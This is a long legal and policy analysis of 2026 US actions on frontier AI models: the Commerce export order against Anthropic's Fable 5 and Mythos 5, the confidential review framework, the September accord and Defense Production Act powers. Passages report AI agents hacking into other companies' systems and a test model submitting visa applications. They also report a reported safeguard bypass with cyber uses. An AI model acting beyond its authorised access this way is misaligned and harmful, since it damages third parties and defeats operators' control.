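Amazon researchers then found a way around some of the safeguards, and the White House learned of it. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, argued in calls with senior officials that the bypass was narrow. Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026) cites a source who said officials gave the company 90 minutes to pull the model.

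On June 12, Anthropic received an is-informed letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. It required a license before any export, reexport or transfer of either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to a Bloomberg report in News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The requirement covered Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic could not tell which of its users were foreign, so it turned both models off for everyone.

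Lutnick's stated reason was the risk that military-intelligence agencies in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models. He gave Anthropic no details of the evidence. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) summarizes the administration's account, which David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, later gave in public. Sacks said that a trusted partner of both sides had demonstrated the bypass, that it enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon", and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model.

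Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) disputes how serious the bypass was. The company said the demonstration had found a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could also find. Anthropic had an interest in saying so, but more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter supporting its position.

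On June 26, Lutnick dropped the license requirement for giving Mythos 5 to a list of approved organizations and their foreign employees, and to Anthropic's foreign employees. Fable 5 stayed restricted, and Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*. The order covered only foreign persons, so an American company with only American staff had never needed to be on a list. But because Anthropic had cut off access for everyone, the list determined which American organizations got the model back.

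Four days later, on June 30, Lutnick withdrew the requirement for both models. Anthropic began restoring Fable 5 on July 1, as Baran (2026) reports in *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. Lutnick cited Anthropic's commitments to find and address security risks, work with the government on standards for current and future releases, and report malicious activity. Anthropic had also trained a filter that it said blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). Spencer Fane is a law firm that had represented a customer that sued over the order.

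### The power over emerging technologies

Lutnick cited two legal authorities. The first, 50 U.S.C. § 4817(b)(1), is part of ECRA. It tells Commerce to control certain emerging technologies and, according to the text on FindLaw, lets the department use interim controls, such as notifying a company that it needs an export license. Congress therefore foresaw that Commerce might act by letter. An export-control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power before.

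However, the power covers only technology "identified pursuant to subsection (a)". That subsection sets up an interagency process for identifying technologies essential to national security. The agencies must consider how far other countries have developed the technology, how controls would affect American developers, and whether controls would work. The process must include a notice and comment period.

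The letter arrived three days after Fable 5 became public, which left no time for public comment on the model. The government would have to show that an earlier process had identified a wider class of technology that included Fable 5.

On June 18, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House asked Lutnick whether Commerce had followed the process and, if not, what allowed the department to skip it. Their letter, which Rep. Liccardo's office published as *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the "Claude Mythos 5"* (2026), cites the wrong paragraph of § 4817 for the comment period, though the section does require one. The members asked 12 questions, including what the factual basis was for the military-intelligence finding, whether unrestricted models had the same abilities, and who would decide when access could return.

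Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told the House Foreign Affairs Committee in July that the letter had not gone through interagency review and did not need to. According to S&P Global (2026), the State, Defense and Energy departments review license applications but do not have to formally sign off on is-informed letters.

That may be a good answer under the second authority Lutnick cited, but it doesn't work for § 4817. Kessler described the process for deciding whether to grant a license, whereas the process in § 4817(a) determines which technologies the government may control under that section at all.

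The government could reply that "interim" controls would be little use if Commerce had to wait for public comments before imposing them. A court might find that persuasive for a technology that agencies were already studying. But the sentence permitting interim controls applies them to technology already identified. In setting the level of control, the Secretary must also consider which countries face export restrictions and who is likely to use the technology. The order treated Canadians and Russians alike, so it is hard to see how it reflected those factors.

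### Can a rule about military intelligence cover every foreigner?

The second authority, 15 C.F.R. § 744.22(b), requires no public process. It lets BIS require a license for "specific exports, reexports, or transfers" of any item subject to the EAR. To do so, BIS must find an unacceptable risk that the item will serve military intelligence in Belarus, Burma, Cambodia, China, Russia, Venezuela or a few other countries, such as Iran and North Korea.

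Commerce's use of such a provision to restrict all foreign nationals is less odd than Harvard Law Review suggests, because the provision covers "diversion", in which an item goes first to a harmless recipient and later to a dangerous one. If BIS feared that a buyer in Ireland would pass a product on to Russian military intelligence, it could require a license for the sale to Ireland. The text does not limit the requirement to exports addressed to the named countries.

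The word "specific" is a harder problem for the government. Most of Commerce's is-informed letters about chips and chipmaking equipment have dealt with particular counterparties, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026). The June letter named two models but covered every destination and every foreign person. Government lawyers could argue that naming the products is specific enough. They could add that anyone can sign up for an online service under a false name, so the risk of diversion doesn't depend much on where a customer claims to be from.

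Mayer Brown considers a worldwide requirement on these grounds unprecedented, but accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities give the concern about foreign military intelligence some factual basis. The case for including Anthropic's own foreign employees is weaker, because the company knows who they are and supervises their work. BIS would need some other reason to think that a Canadian researcher in San Francisco posed a risk of diversion.

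Another objection, that finding flaws in commercial software is not a "military-intelligence end use," probably fails. Such work might not qualify, because the regulation limits the term to developing, operating or maintaining certain listed military items, or incorporating something into them, in support of a military-intelligence agency. But BIS can also act on the risk that an item will reach a military-intelligence *end user*, such as Russia's GRU, even if the use falls outside that definition.

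The letter required Anthropic to obtain licenses, but under the same regulation, BIS will review applications "with a presumption of denial". Anthropic therefore could not expect licenses for its ordinary foreign customers unless Commerce made an exception to its policy.

### Is a reply an export?

Both authorities cover only exports, reexports and transfers. If a customer who types a question into Fable receives no export, even a well-founded fear of Russian intelligence would not justify the order.

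Under the ordinary definition of an export, giving a user in France access to a model would count only if the model's weights left the United States. But developers such as Anthropic typically keep the weights on American servers and send only the model's answers abroad, as Reddie (2026) explains in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*.

Serving a foreign user in Ohio would be an export only if Anthropic were to "release" technology or source code to that user. The model's replies do not reveal its weights, architecture or code, and Harvard Law Review calls it "a considerable stretch" to treat a user's exchange with the model as a release of the model.

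The government's position on deemed exports in general is much stronger. Congress wrote the concept into ECRA, which defines "export" to include the release or transfer of "technology or source code" to a foreign person in the United States (U.S. Code, *War and National Defense*, 2021). That is firmer support than Harvard Law Review describes when it says Congress appears to have ratified the concept by acquiescence. A court would not reject the order simply because it applied to people in the United States, but the definition requires that the person receive technology or source code.

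BIS's advisory opinions on hosted software also favor Anthropic's customers, and Mayer Brown says the letter appears to rest on the opposite view. The firm also points to the Remote Access Security Act, a pending bill that would authorize BIS to regulate remote access. The House passed it in January 2026, apparently believing BIS lacked this power. The bill is weaker evidence than the opinions, since legislators sometimes pass a bill just to settle a doubt, and one chamber's view in 2026 is little guide to what Congress enacted in 2018.

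The government's best reply is probably that access to a model gradually gives away its technology through distillation. A competitor can send the model an enormous number of questions and train its own model on the answers, gaining some of the original's abilities without seeing the weights. Anthropic itself has often warned that Chinese developers such as DeepSeek do this.

Harvard Law Review answers with a comparison to object code, from which an engineer can sometimes reconstruct source code, although the work is slow and difficult. The EAR nevertheless exclude object code from deemed exports, so the possibility of extraction alone doesn't seem to be enough for a deemed export. The comparison would be less convincing if distillation were much easier than reverse engineering. Even then, the ease of distillation would support a limit on bulk querying better than a ban on one student's questions.

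The object-code exclusion could have helped Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States more directly, if weights count as object code. If weights count as technology, the order could cover those employees as long as the finding of risk also covered them. The exclusion for published material probably would not have helped anyone keep access, because Anthropic had offered Fable to the public without publishing its weights.

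### Could the answers themselves be controlled?

Rozenshtein's theory that a single answer can be controlled technology does not depend on whether a chat releases the model. The EAR cover some tools for cyberattacks, so an answer that gives someone the information needed to build or use such a tool might qualify. That answer would clearly be released, because the user receives it.

By itself, this would justify controlling only certain answers, because most of what people ask a chatbot has nothing to do with controlled items. To defend a ban on all foreign access, Commerce would have to argue that Fable's safeguards could not reliably block the dangerous answers and that only a ban would. Rozenshtein, who wrote before the letter's legal grounds were public, considered the government's authority plausible but thought this argument depended on disputed facts.

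Harvard Law Review raises two objections. First, Lutnick's letter targeted the models and did not mention particular outputs or the controlled items those outputs might help someone make. Second, BIS does not count potential access to technology as a release, and an answer that nobody has requested yet is at most potential access.

The government's case depends partly on what the reported bypass produced. Published information is not subject to the EAR, so if the demonstration revealed only publicly known vulnerabilities, as Anthropic maintains, the model's answers may have fallen outside export law. The government would have a much stronger case if a model had found an unknown flaw and written working attack code for it.

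ECRA also bars Commerce from using the act to control items that are exempt under the main sanctions statute, which protects "informational materials". This limit appears in § 4813(b) and again in the section on emerging technologies, although Harvard Law Review states that export law lacks it. The exemption leaves out some exports that the government already controlled for security reasons, and it is unsettled whether it covers a chatbot or its answers. A developer that challenged a future control on published weights could at least raise this argument alongside a First Amendment one.

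### How much a court could have done

On June 23, Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, sued in federal court in Washington. The San Jose company makes drafting and case-management tools for lawyers and employed Canadian developers who worked from Canada. It told the court that the harm was "immediate, irreparable, and existential", according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). Anthropic did not join the suit.

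In *Legion Legaltech v. United States*, Legion alleged that the order went beyond what ECRA, the sanctions statute and the Administrative Procedure Act (APA) allow, as MLex reports in *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5 ban* (2026). Legion dropped the case after access to the models returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, so the court did not decide whether the order was lawful.

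Legion would have had trouble winning. People who ask a court to set aside an agency's decision as unlawful or arbitrary usually rely on the APA, but ECRA exempts export-control functions from most of the APA, including its rules on judicial review and its general requirement of public comment on new regulations (50 U.S.C. § 4821). The comment period in § 4817 still applies because it comes from ECRA itself, but a challenger cannot use the APA to enforce it.

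That leaves the claim that the agency acted *ultra vires*, or beyond any power Congress gave it. In 2022, the federal appeals court in Washington ruled against FedEx and Changji Esquel, a Chinese textile company, which had each brought such a claim over Commerce's use of its export powers. A challenger has to show that the agency plainly violated a clear statutory command, not just that it chose the worse of two readings. In *Nuclear Regulatory Commission v. Texas* (2025), the Supreme Court said these claims rarely succeed and compared them to a Hail Mary pass in football.

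The best objection on an ordinary reading is that a chat reply is not a release, but under this standard the government could present that as a reasonable disagreement about a word. Legion might have done better to invoke a provision that expressly limits Commerce, such as the ban on controlling informational materials. The government's failure to identify a technology first might also have undermined its reliance on § 4817, but it could still have relied on § 744.22.

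Courts can generally hear constitutional claims even when the APA does not apply. In *Ralls v. CFIUS* (2014), the same appeals court heard a challenge from a Chinese-owned company that the president had ordered to give up several wind-farm projects on national-security grounds. It held that due process entitled the company to see the unclassified evidence and respond to it. Anthropic said it had received only "verbal evidence" before the order took effect, so it could have asked for a similar chance to see the evidence and respond. The government would probably have replied that the danger was urgent and that officials began meeting with the company within days.

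Anthropic could instead have kept serving customers, arguing that hosted access is not an export, and contested any penalty. ECRA guarantees a formal hearing before Commerce imposes a civil penalty, but not before it imposes a license requirement. The statute's maximum civil fine is $300,000 per violation or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. If Commerce counted each foreign user's access as one violation, fines for 1,000 users could reach $300 million. A willful violation is also a crime, punishable by up to 20 years in prison for an individual. Lutnick had threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties", and Anthropic was preparing to go public.

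### What remains after the withdrawal

Lutnick's June 30 letter ended the license requirement, but Commerce did not give up the legal theory behind it. The department kept the right to reimpose the requirement if circumstances change or Anthropic breaks its commitments. Spencer Fane notes that the specific terms of those commitments have not been disclosed, and that the letter sets no criteria for reimposing controls and provides no hearing or appeal.

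The government would normally argue that withdrawing an order leaves a court nothing to decide. Here, the express threat to reimpose the order might help a plaintiff avoid dismissal on that ground.

The episode sets little legal precedent, because an is-informed letter binds only the company that receives it and no judge endorsed the government's reasoning.

Still, BIS evidently thinks it can use the June approach again. Kessler told the House committee that companies now know the bureau has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they don't follow the path in the president's June order.

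The Anthropic dispute also left open what would happen if BIS sent a similar letter to a developer about to publish a model's weights. BIS could call the upload an export to every country at once, and the developer would reply that publishing weights needs no license. A letter that arrived after publication would be too late to stop the release.

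## Is the government's voluntary review voluntary in practice?

The review is legally voluntary. A developer that declines it breaks no rule, and no official can fine the developer or forbid the launch for that reason alone. But the leading developers have strong reasons to take part, because the Commerce Department forced Anthropic's models offline in June and a senior official has since tied that power to cooperation with the review. Outsiders can't easily judge how free developers are to decline, because the government keeps the terms confidential.

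### From finished model to launch

A large American developer with a closed model more capable than any other would probably deal first with CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body. On May 5, 2026, Commerce announced that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI would hand over new models before deploying them, so that government scientists could look for security flaws. Officials hoped to spot threats from cyberattacks to military misuse, according to a Reuters report in ARY News' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website*. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) called the agreements a sharp change for an administration that had favored rapid innovation without guardrails.

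The page announcing the agreements later disappeared from the Commerce Department's website, and Reuters got no explanation. Its removal doesn't cancel the agreements, but the public now learns less about the testing. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross has also told CAISI to stop publishing reports on its evaluations of advanced models, according to Value The Markets' *Federal AI Testing Body Limits Public Findings Amid National Security Concerns*.

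Next, the developer can enter the voluntary framework under the June executive order, in which the government, and then trusted partners, get access to the model before the public does. The developer could legally skip any of these steps unless it has signed a binding promise not to.

*White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reports, citing three people familiar with the policy, that the framework would not apply to open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights. The exemption makes some sense while open models trail the best closed ones. But if an open model took the lead, the government would have no agreed way to examine it before its release, which nobody could undo.

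### The unpublished framework

On August 3 a White House official said the framework was complete, but the White House would not say what it contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The next day, officials went over it with representatives of more than ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and Microsoft. Gao (2026), in the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reports that people at the meeting were still discussing whether they needed another one to settle details, so the framework may not have been complete.

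The White House does not plan to publish the framework and will share the details only with companies in the process, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). Constantin's *The White House says its AI framework is done* (2026) points out that the framework is not classified, although the benchmarks are. The government could therefore release the framework without declassifying anything.

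The public record, which consists mostly of the June order and press reports, leaves large gaps.

| Question | What is known | What is not public |
|---|---|---|
| Which models does it cover? | Closed models with advanced cyber capabilities | The score that a model must reach |
| How long does it take? | The government gets up to 30 days before trusted partners do | How long the partner stage lasts, and whether officials may ask for more time |
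| Who is in charge? | The NSA's director designates the models | Who, if anyone, tells a developer that it can launch |
| What if officials find a danger? | The order gives them no veto | Whether they would ask for a delay or refer the case to the export-control office |

In August no single department was in charge of dealing with the companies. Cairncross, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick led the work jointly, according to Gao. Conner raises another open question, whether taking part prevents a developer from sharing its model with foreign governments. This would matter to a developer such as one that has promised early access to Britain's AI Security Institute.

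The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued federal agencies for the framework's records (Hale, 2026, *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*). The government quickly produced 132 pages, but Gary Marcus, an AI researcher and industry critic who saw them, wrote that they revealed the framework only "very partly" (*Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, 2026). Cairncross's office later refused to hand over key documents despite a September agreement with the group, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

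The secrecy also affects competition. Stan (2026) notes in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic reviewed a draft of the framework, while officials largely left open-source developers out of the preview. A company that has read the terms can plan a launch around them, but a newcomer with a record-setting closed model would have to ask the government for the terms and might not know its model was covered until it asked.

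### How OpenAI launched GPT-5.6

OpenAI's launch of GPT-5.6 is the clearest known case of a company changing a release because officials asked. OpenAI had planned to release the model to everyone on June 26, 2026, two weeks after the export order against Anthropic. It had already shown the government its plans and the model's capabilities. "At their request, we are starting with a limited preview," the company announced that day. The preview went to a small group of partners whose identities OpenAI had shared with the government.

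Sam Altman, OpenAI's CEO, called this "bad news" in a post that the Center for American Progress quotes, and said the company was working with the government to reach general availability "as fast as we can". On July 8, twelve days after the preview began, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad launch.

The August framework did not exist yet, so no published procedure applied. The preview looked a lot like the partner stage in the June order, except that OpenAI apparently waited to hear from the government before going further, which the order does not require.

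Accounts differ on how much control officials had over the preview. OpenAI said only that it told the government who was taking part. Gao reports that officials had to approve access one partner at a time. That would be much closer to a license, since the government would have been choosing a private company's customers. "Green light" could also mean either that officials gave a permission OpenAI thought it needed, or only that they had no more requests.

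When a later model such as Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra is released, the public cannot tell from the release alone whether officials previewed it, asked for changes or never looked at it, because the government keeps the framework and its benchmark results secret. OpenAI's customers learned about the June request only because OpenAI announced it.

### The September accord

By September the administration was under pressure over a different problem, after OpenAI and Anthropic reported that their AI agents had hacked into other companies' systems. On September 29, Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Trump told agencies that day to use the term "super intelligence" for AI. The chief executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta and Nvidia signed, as did OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Elon Musk for xAI (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six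 AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Microsoft, which has a testing agreement with CAISI, did not sign.

The accord calls for four layers of controls and audits at each company that trains and deploys frontier models:

1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during both training and deployment. They cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and should keep models from hacking into systems.
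2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees all this and receives reports from the people doing it.

None of the four layers requires a company to hold back a model until an auditor or official approves it. A company could receive a damning audit, promise to fix the problems, and release its next model in the meantime without clearly breaking the accord.

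The accord is not legally binding. Congress did not pass it and no agency issued it as a regulation. It reads as a joint statement of what the companies intend to do. Its text, as quoted in webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026), says that in time it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", which suggests that they are not already law. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and, in remarks Reuters reported in The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026), "almost like a constitution, in a way". Amodei told reporters it was only "a start", according to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

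### The task force and the December deadline

Five days after the signing, Trump announced an AI task force called the Super Intelligence Force (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. The vice chairs are Andrew Ferguson, who heads the Federal Trade Commission (FTC); Emil Michael, an undersecretary of defense; and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office.

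The task force first acted after a model that Anthropic was testing submitted visa applications, according to a State Department spokesman cited in Gold (2026), *Trump AI directive sparks questions*. The task force's leaders then warned all AI companies that late notification and inadequate fixes "will not be tolerated". Michael is to build a system for companies to warn the government early about breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (ways around a model's safeguards).

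At its October 15 meeting, the task force adopted a charter that gave it 120 days, until about February 12, 2027, to settle how the government should handle the technology (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). It did not discuss any new laws or rules at the meeting. A presidential task force cannot fine a company or block a release on its own authority, though some of its leaders run agencies with enforcement powers.

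The accord had no dates until December 3, when the task force met with the companies. The White House then published a schedule (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). By December 31, each company is to hire an external auditor, form an internal team to monitor model safety, and announce a timeline for technical safety controls. By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and to "aim" to hold a meeting of an independent board committee that will review compliance. The listed companies are the September signers, with SpaceX in place of xAI.

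A company that misses the December 31 date faces no penalty under the accord (Faisal 2026, *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*). It would probably get bad publicity and have to explain itself to Clayton. It might also run a legal risk if it falsely told customers that it had an auditor, because the FTC can sue companies for deceiving consumers. The violation would be the false statement rather than the missed date, which a company could openly admit without deceiving anyone.

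The company can also meet the deadline just by hiring the auditor, because there is no deadline for finishing the audit. It could sign a contract on December 31 and release a record-setting model on January 1. In *Schellman CEO* (2026), Avani Desai, the head of Schellman, a firm that sells such assessments, raises the further problem of who audits the auditors.

### Is this licensing by another name?

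Adam Conner, who runs technology policy at the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argues that the administration now has, in effect, a licensing regime, because it sets the standards that models must meet, influences who gets them early, and decides when companies may release them. Conner accepts that no single step amounts to licensing and that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, but objects to the combination because the export order works as an implicit threat behind every later request.

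Conner is especially worried about favoritism. The administration could secretly approve the Republican National Committee as a trusted partner shortly before an election, but not the Democratic National Committee. It could also delay one company's model while clearing one from a rival in which the president's family had invested. These cases are hypothetical, but under an unpublished process the public might never learn of a real one.

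Juan Londoño of the libertarian Cato Institute reaches a similar conclusion from the other side of politics. In *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI* (2026), he writes that the review is technically voluntary but in practice a "licensing system in disguise", and in some ways worse than the FDA's. An established approval process has to act on technical grounds, give reasons and allow appeals. But nobody outside the review knows what made GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Fable too dangerous to release, or what later made them safe enough.

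Defenders of the arrangement can answer that the companies agreed to it. OpenAI accepted a request, and the developers in CAISI's program signed up. The June order sets no penalty for declining, and Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) points out that the order gives the government no authority to approve or block launches. Officials often ask businesses for favors, and a developer may accept because it gets early customers, free testing by people with classified knowledge of threats, and someone to share the blame if things go wrong.

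The defenders are right that the review is formally voluntary, since a company that launches without clearance breaks no rule. It is harder to say what would happen to a leading developer that refused the review.

The Anthropic episode is weaker evidence on this question than the critics suggest. Londoño infers from it that companies refusing the tests will likely face retaliation. But by its own account Anthropic had worked with officials on testing Fable before the launch, and the dispute was over a bypass that came to light afterwards. The episode therefore shows that a developer can lose its model despite cooperating, but not what happens to one that refuses the tests.

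Jeffrey Kessler gave better evidence in July, when he warned Congress that BIS could limit the spread of models if companies did not follow the path in the June order. His warning comes close to stating a consequence for declining a review that the order calls voluntary. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, calls the result a system of "soft compliance". Gao reports Ji as saying that once the White House decides a model is a security risk, the company has no room to refuse.

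Ji's claim seems about right for a large developer of closed models, which may have government contracts to protect, foreign customers that an export order could cut off, and investors who dislike surprises. It seems too strong for a small company that intends only to publish its weights. Such a company has less to lose, the framework reportedly does not cover it, and export law does not ordinarily apply to published weights. The informal pressure is therefore strongest on closed models, whose release a company can still reverse.

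### When a request becomes coercion

Officials are allowed to try to persuade a company, but if they threaten it to suppress speech, the company can have a constitutional claim even if no official issued an order. The leading recent case is *National Rifle Association v. Vullo*, which the Supreme Court decided unanimously in May 2024.

Maria Vullo ran New York's financial regulator. After the 2018 school shooting in Parkland, Florida, she allegedly met with executives of the insurance market Lloyd's and offered to go easy on violations of insurance law if Lloyd's stopped insuring gun groups, especially the NRA. She also published letters that encouraged insurers and banks to reconsider their ties to such groups. The Supreme Court held that this conduct, if it happened as alleged, violated the First Amendment. Some of the insurance violations were real and Vullo had the power to pursue them,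 but an official may not use a lawful power as leverage to punish or suppress someone's speech.

Courts ask whether a reasonable person would take the official's conduct, in context, as a threat of government action meant to punish or suppress speech. They consider the official's words and tone, whether the official has regulatory power over the listener, whether the listener took the message as a threat, and whether the official mentioned adverse consequences. No single factor is decisive, and a threat can be implicit.

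On the public facts, OpenAI would have had a moderate case at best. The government had power over the company and had used it against a competitor two weeks earlier. But both sides described the June message as a request, and neither Altman's post nor the company's announcement mentioned a threat. Private messages might show otherwise. A developer that received the same request today could also cite Kessler, who named both the power and the conduct that might trigger it in testimony.

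A larger obstacle is that *Vullo* protects speech. Vullo allegedly wanted to weaken the NRA's political message. Officials who delay a model because it can break into computer networks are not obviously punishing anyone's message, and it is unsettled how far releasing a model counts as speech. *Vullo* would fit much better if officials had told a developer that its review would go faster once the model stopped criticizing the president. The Center for American Progress considers secret demands about content easy to imagine, given the administration's order against "woke AI".

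A developer might instead argue that the government had imposed a licensing system that Congress never authorized. That claim would not depend on speech. But courts generally review only agency actions that have legal consequences, and a request formally has none, so the developer would have to persuade a judge that the request was in practice an order.

Customers who lost access would have an even harder time in court. In *Murthy v. Missouri*, also from 2024, social media users complained that federal officials had pressured platforms into removing posts. The Court dismissed the case because the users could not show that the pressure, rather than the platforms' own judgment, had caused the removals or would cause more. OpenAI's customers could at least have cited the company's statement that it limited the preview at the government's request. But they would have had to sue quickly, because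 the limits lasted twelve days.

A developer that sued over such pressure would be unlikely to win damages. When the NRA's case went back to the federal appeals court in New York, the court held in 2025 that Vullo was immune from damages because the law had not been clear enough in 2018. Suing a federal official personally for damages over the First Amendment is even harder. The developer would therefore mainly be asking a judge to order the pressure to stop, and it would be suing the same government that would review its next model.

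## What other national security and emergency powers could stop a release?

Apart from export controls, no national security or emergency law clearly lets the government stop an American company from releasing a model just because the model is too capable. Most of these laws cover something narrower, such as military supplies, dealings with foreigners or the government's own purchases. The Atomic Energy Act could support a court order against publishing a model, but only if the model revealed nuclear weapons secrets.

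### The Defense Production Act

The Defense Production Act (DPA), the 1950 statute behind Biden's reporting rule, lets the president direct private industry for national defense. Its strongest powers are in Title I. Under the U.S. Code's *Priority in contracts and orders*, the president can require a company to accept defense contracts and perform them before other work, and can "allocate materials, services, and facilities" as national defense requires.

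The government regularly uses priority orders, including for software. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*, compares them to jumping a queue, because the Pentagon gets the same product as other customers, only sooner. Such an order could slow the public launch of a hosted model if the developer were short of computing power. It would not forbid the launch, and it would hardly affect an open-weight release, because the model runs on other people's computers.

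Allocation goes further, and the government used it to ration aluminum and copper during the Korean War and to redirect medical supplies during the coronavirus pandemic. A president might likewise try to reserve a new model, or the data centers that run it, for defense work and leave none for the public.

The main obstacle is in the same section, which says the president may not use these powers to control "the general distribution of any material in the civilian market" without finding that the material is scarce, critical and essential to national defense, and that there is no other way to meet defense needs without disrupting the civilian market enough to cause real hardship. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) describes these findings as a condition on all of Title I, but the statute requires them only for control of the civilian market.

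A model's weights are hardly scarce, since the Pentagon can have one copy while the public uses another. An order allocating data centers would be easier to defend because computing power is scarce. But the order's purpose would still have to be supplying the military, not preventing the release of a model the president thinks is too dangerous.

Government lawyers could reply that the restriction mentions only "material", while the power also covers services, and hosted access is a service. That reading fits the text, but it would mean that Congress limited the president's control over materials such as copper but not over any online service. Rozenshtein notes that courts distrust claims of vast power based on ambiguous text. James Baker, a former military appeals judge whom Rozenshtein cites, found that the government has barely used allocation since the Korean War.

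Title VII of the act lets the president collect information from companies. Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues (2024), in *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models*, think this power could support a broad range of efforts to track AI development, and found the main public arguments against Biden's use of it legally dubious. Ball and Frazier (2026), in *Kicking the Tires*, argue that nothing in the act neatly fits an order to hand over a model for vetting. Both could be right, because a vetting order would require the model itself, not just information about it such as test results. A developer could comply with either kind of demand and still release the model.

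Most of the Defense Production Act's powers expire on December 11, 2026, unless Congress renews them. The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) included that date in a stopgap funding bill it drafted in August, which became law in early September, according to GovConWire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*. A few provisions would survive a lapse, but the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026) does not list the Title I powers or the information-gathering power among them. A House bill would renew the act until 2031 and confine Title I to declared emergencies and disasters. That might not be much of a limit, since the president declares national emergencies.

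### The threat to Anthropic

In February 2026 the Pentagon threatened to use the DPA to get more access to an AI company's model, not to restrict access. On February 24, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei until Friday to let the military use Claude without the company's restrictions, according to Axios' *Hegseth gives Anthropic until Friday to back down on AI safeguards* (2026). Otherwise the Pentagon would either label Anthropic a "supply chain risk" or invoke the DPA to make it tailor the model to military needs. Anthropic, whose terms barred the use of Claude for autonomous weapons and for mass surveillance of Americans, refused.

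According to Rozenshtein, if the Pentagon wanted the existing Claude without the contractual restrictions, it could argue that it was only changing the terms of sale. But if it wanted Anthropic to retrain Claude, it would in effect be ordering a new product, which the act does not clearly allow. By default, Commerce's regulations let a company reject a priority order for something it does not supply.

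A president who wanted a developer to remove a model's hacking skills before launch would face the same objection. Another objection would be that Title I contracts concern what a company supplies for national defense, not the version it sells to everyone else.

No court considered these questions. Lawfare reported that by that Friday the administration had apparently dropped the DPA threat in favor of the supply-chain label and a government-wide ban on Anthropic's products. But a threat can work without a court's approval because refusing a DPA order can be a crime. A company would probably comply under protest and ask a judge for emergency relief.

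### The supply-chain-risk designation

Hegseth made the formal determination against Anthropic on March 3. Three days later the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered the company's products removed within 180 days, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

This determination relied on the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Under the act, an agency head must find in writing that excluding a supplier is necessary to protect national security and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available, according to the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). A supply chain risk is the risk that someone may sabotage or otherwise manipulate a product to spy on, disrupt or interfere with how it works.

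The findings let an agency refuse to buy from a supplier and bar contractors from using the supplier in their work for the agency. They do not stop the supplier from selling to anyone else. A defense contractor can still use Claude for its commercial work, and Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public three months after the designation.

The Pentagon had also designated Anthropic under another statute, which the law firm Jones Walker identifies as 10 U.S.C. § 3252, so Anthropic sued in two courts. In August a federal judge in San Francisco found that designation unlawful, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). But on September 25 the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the designation under the 2018 act by two votes to one.

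The majority relied heavily on Anthropic's control over how Claude behaves. The company trains restrictions into the model, and these had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked. The company and the Pentagon had also disagreed about whether the contract allowed Claude's use in an ongoing military operation overseas. The court rejected Anthropic's First Amendment claim, reasoning that the Pentagon had acted because the company refused an essential contract term, not because the company supported more regulation of AI.

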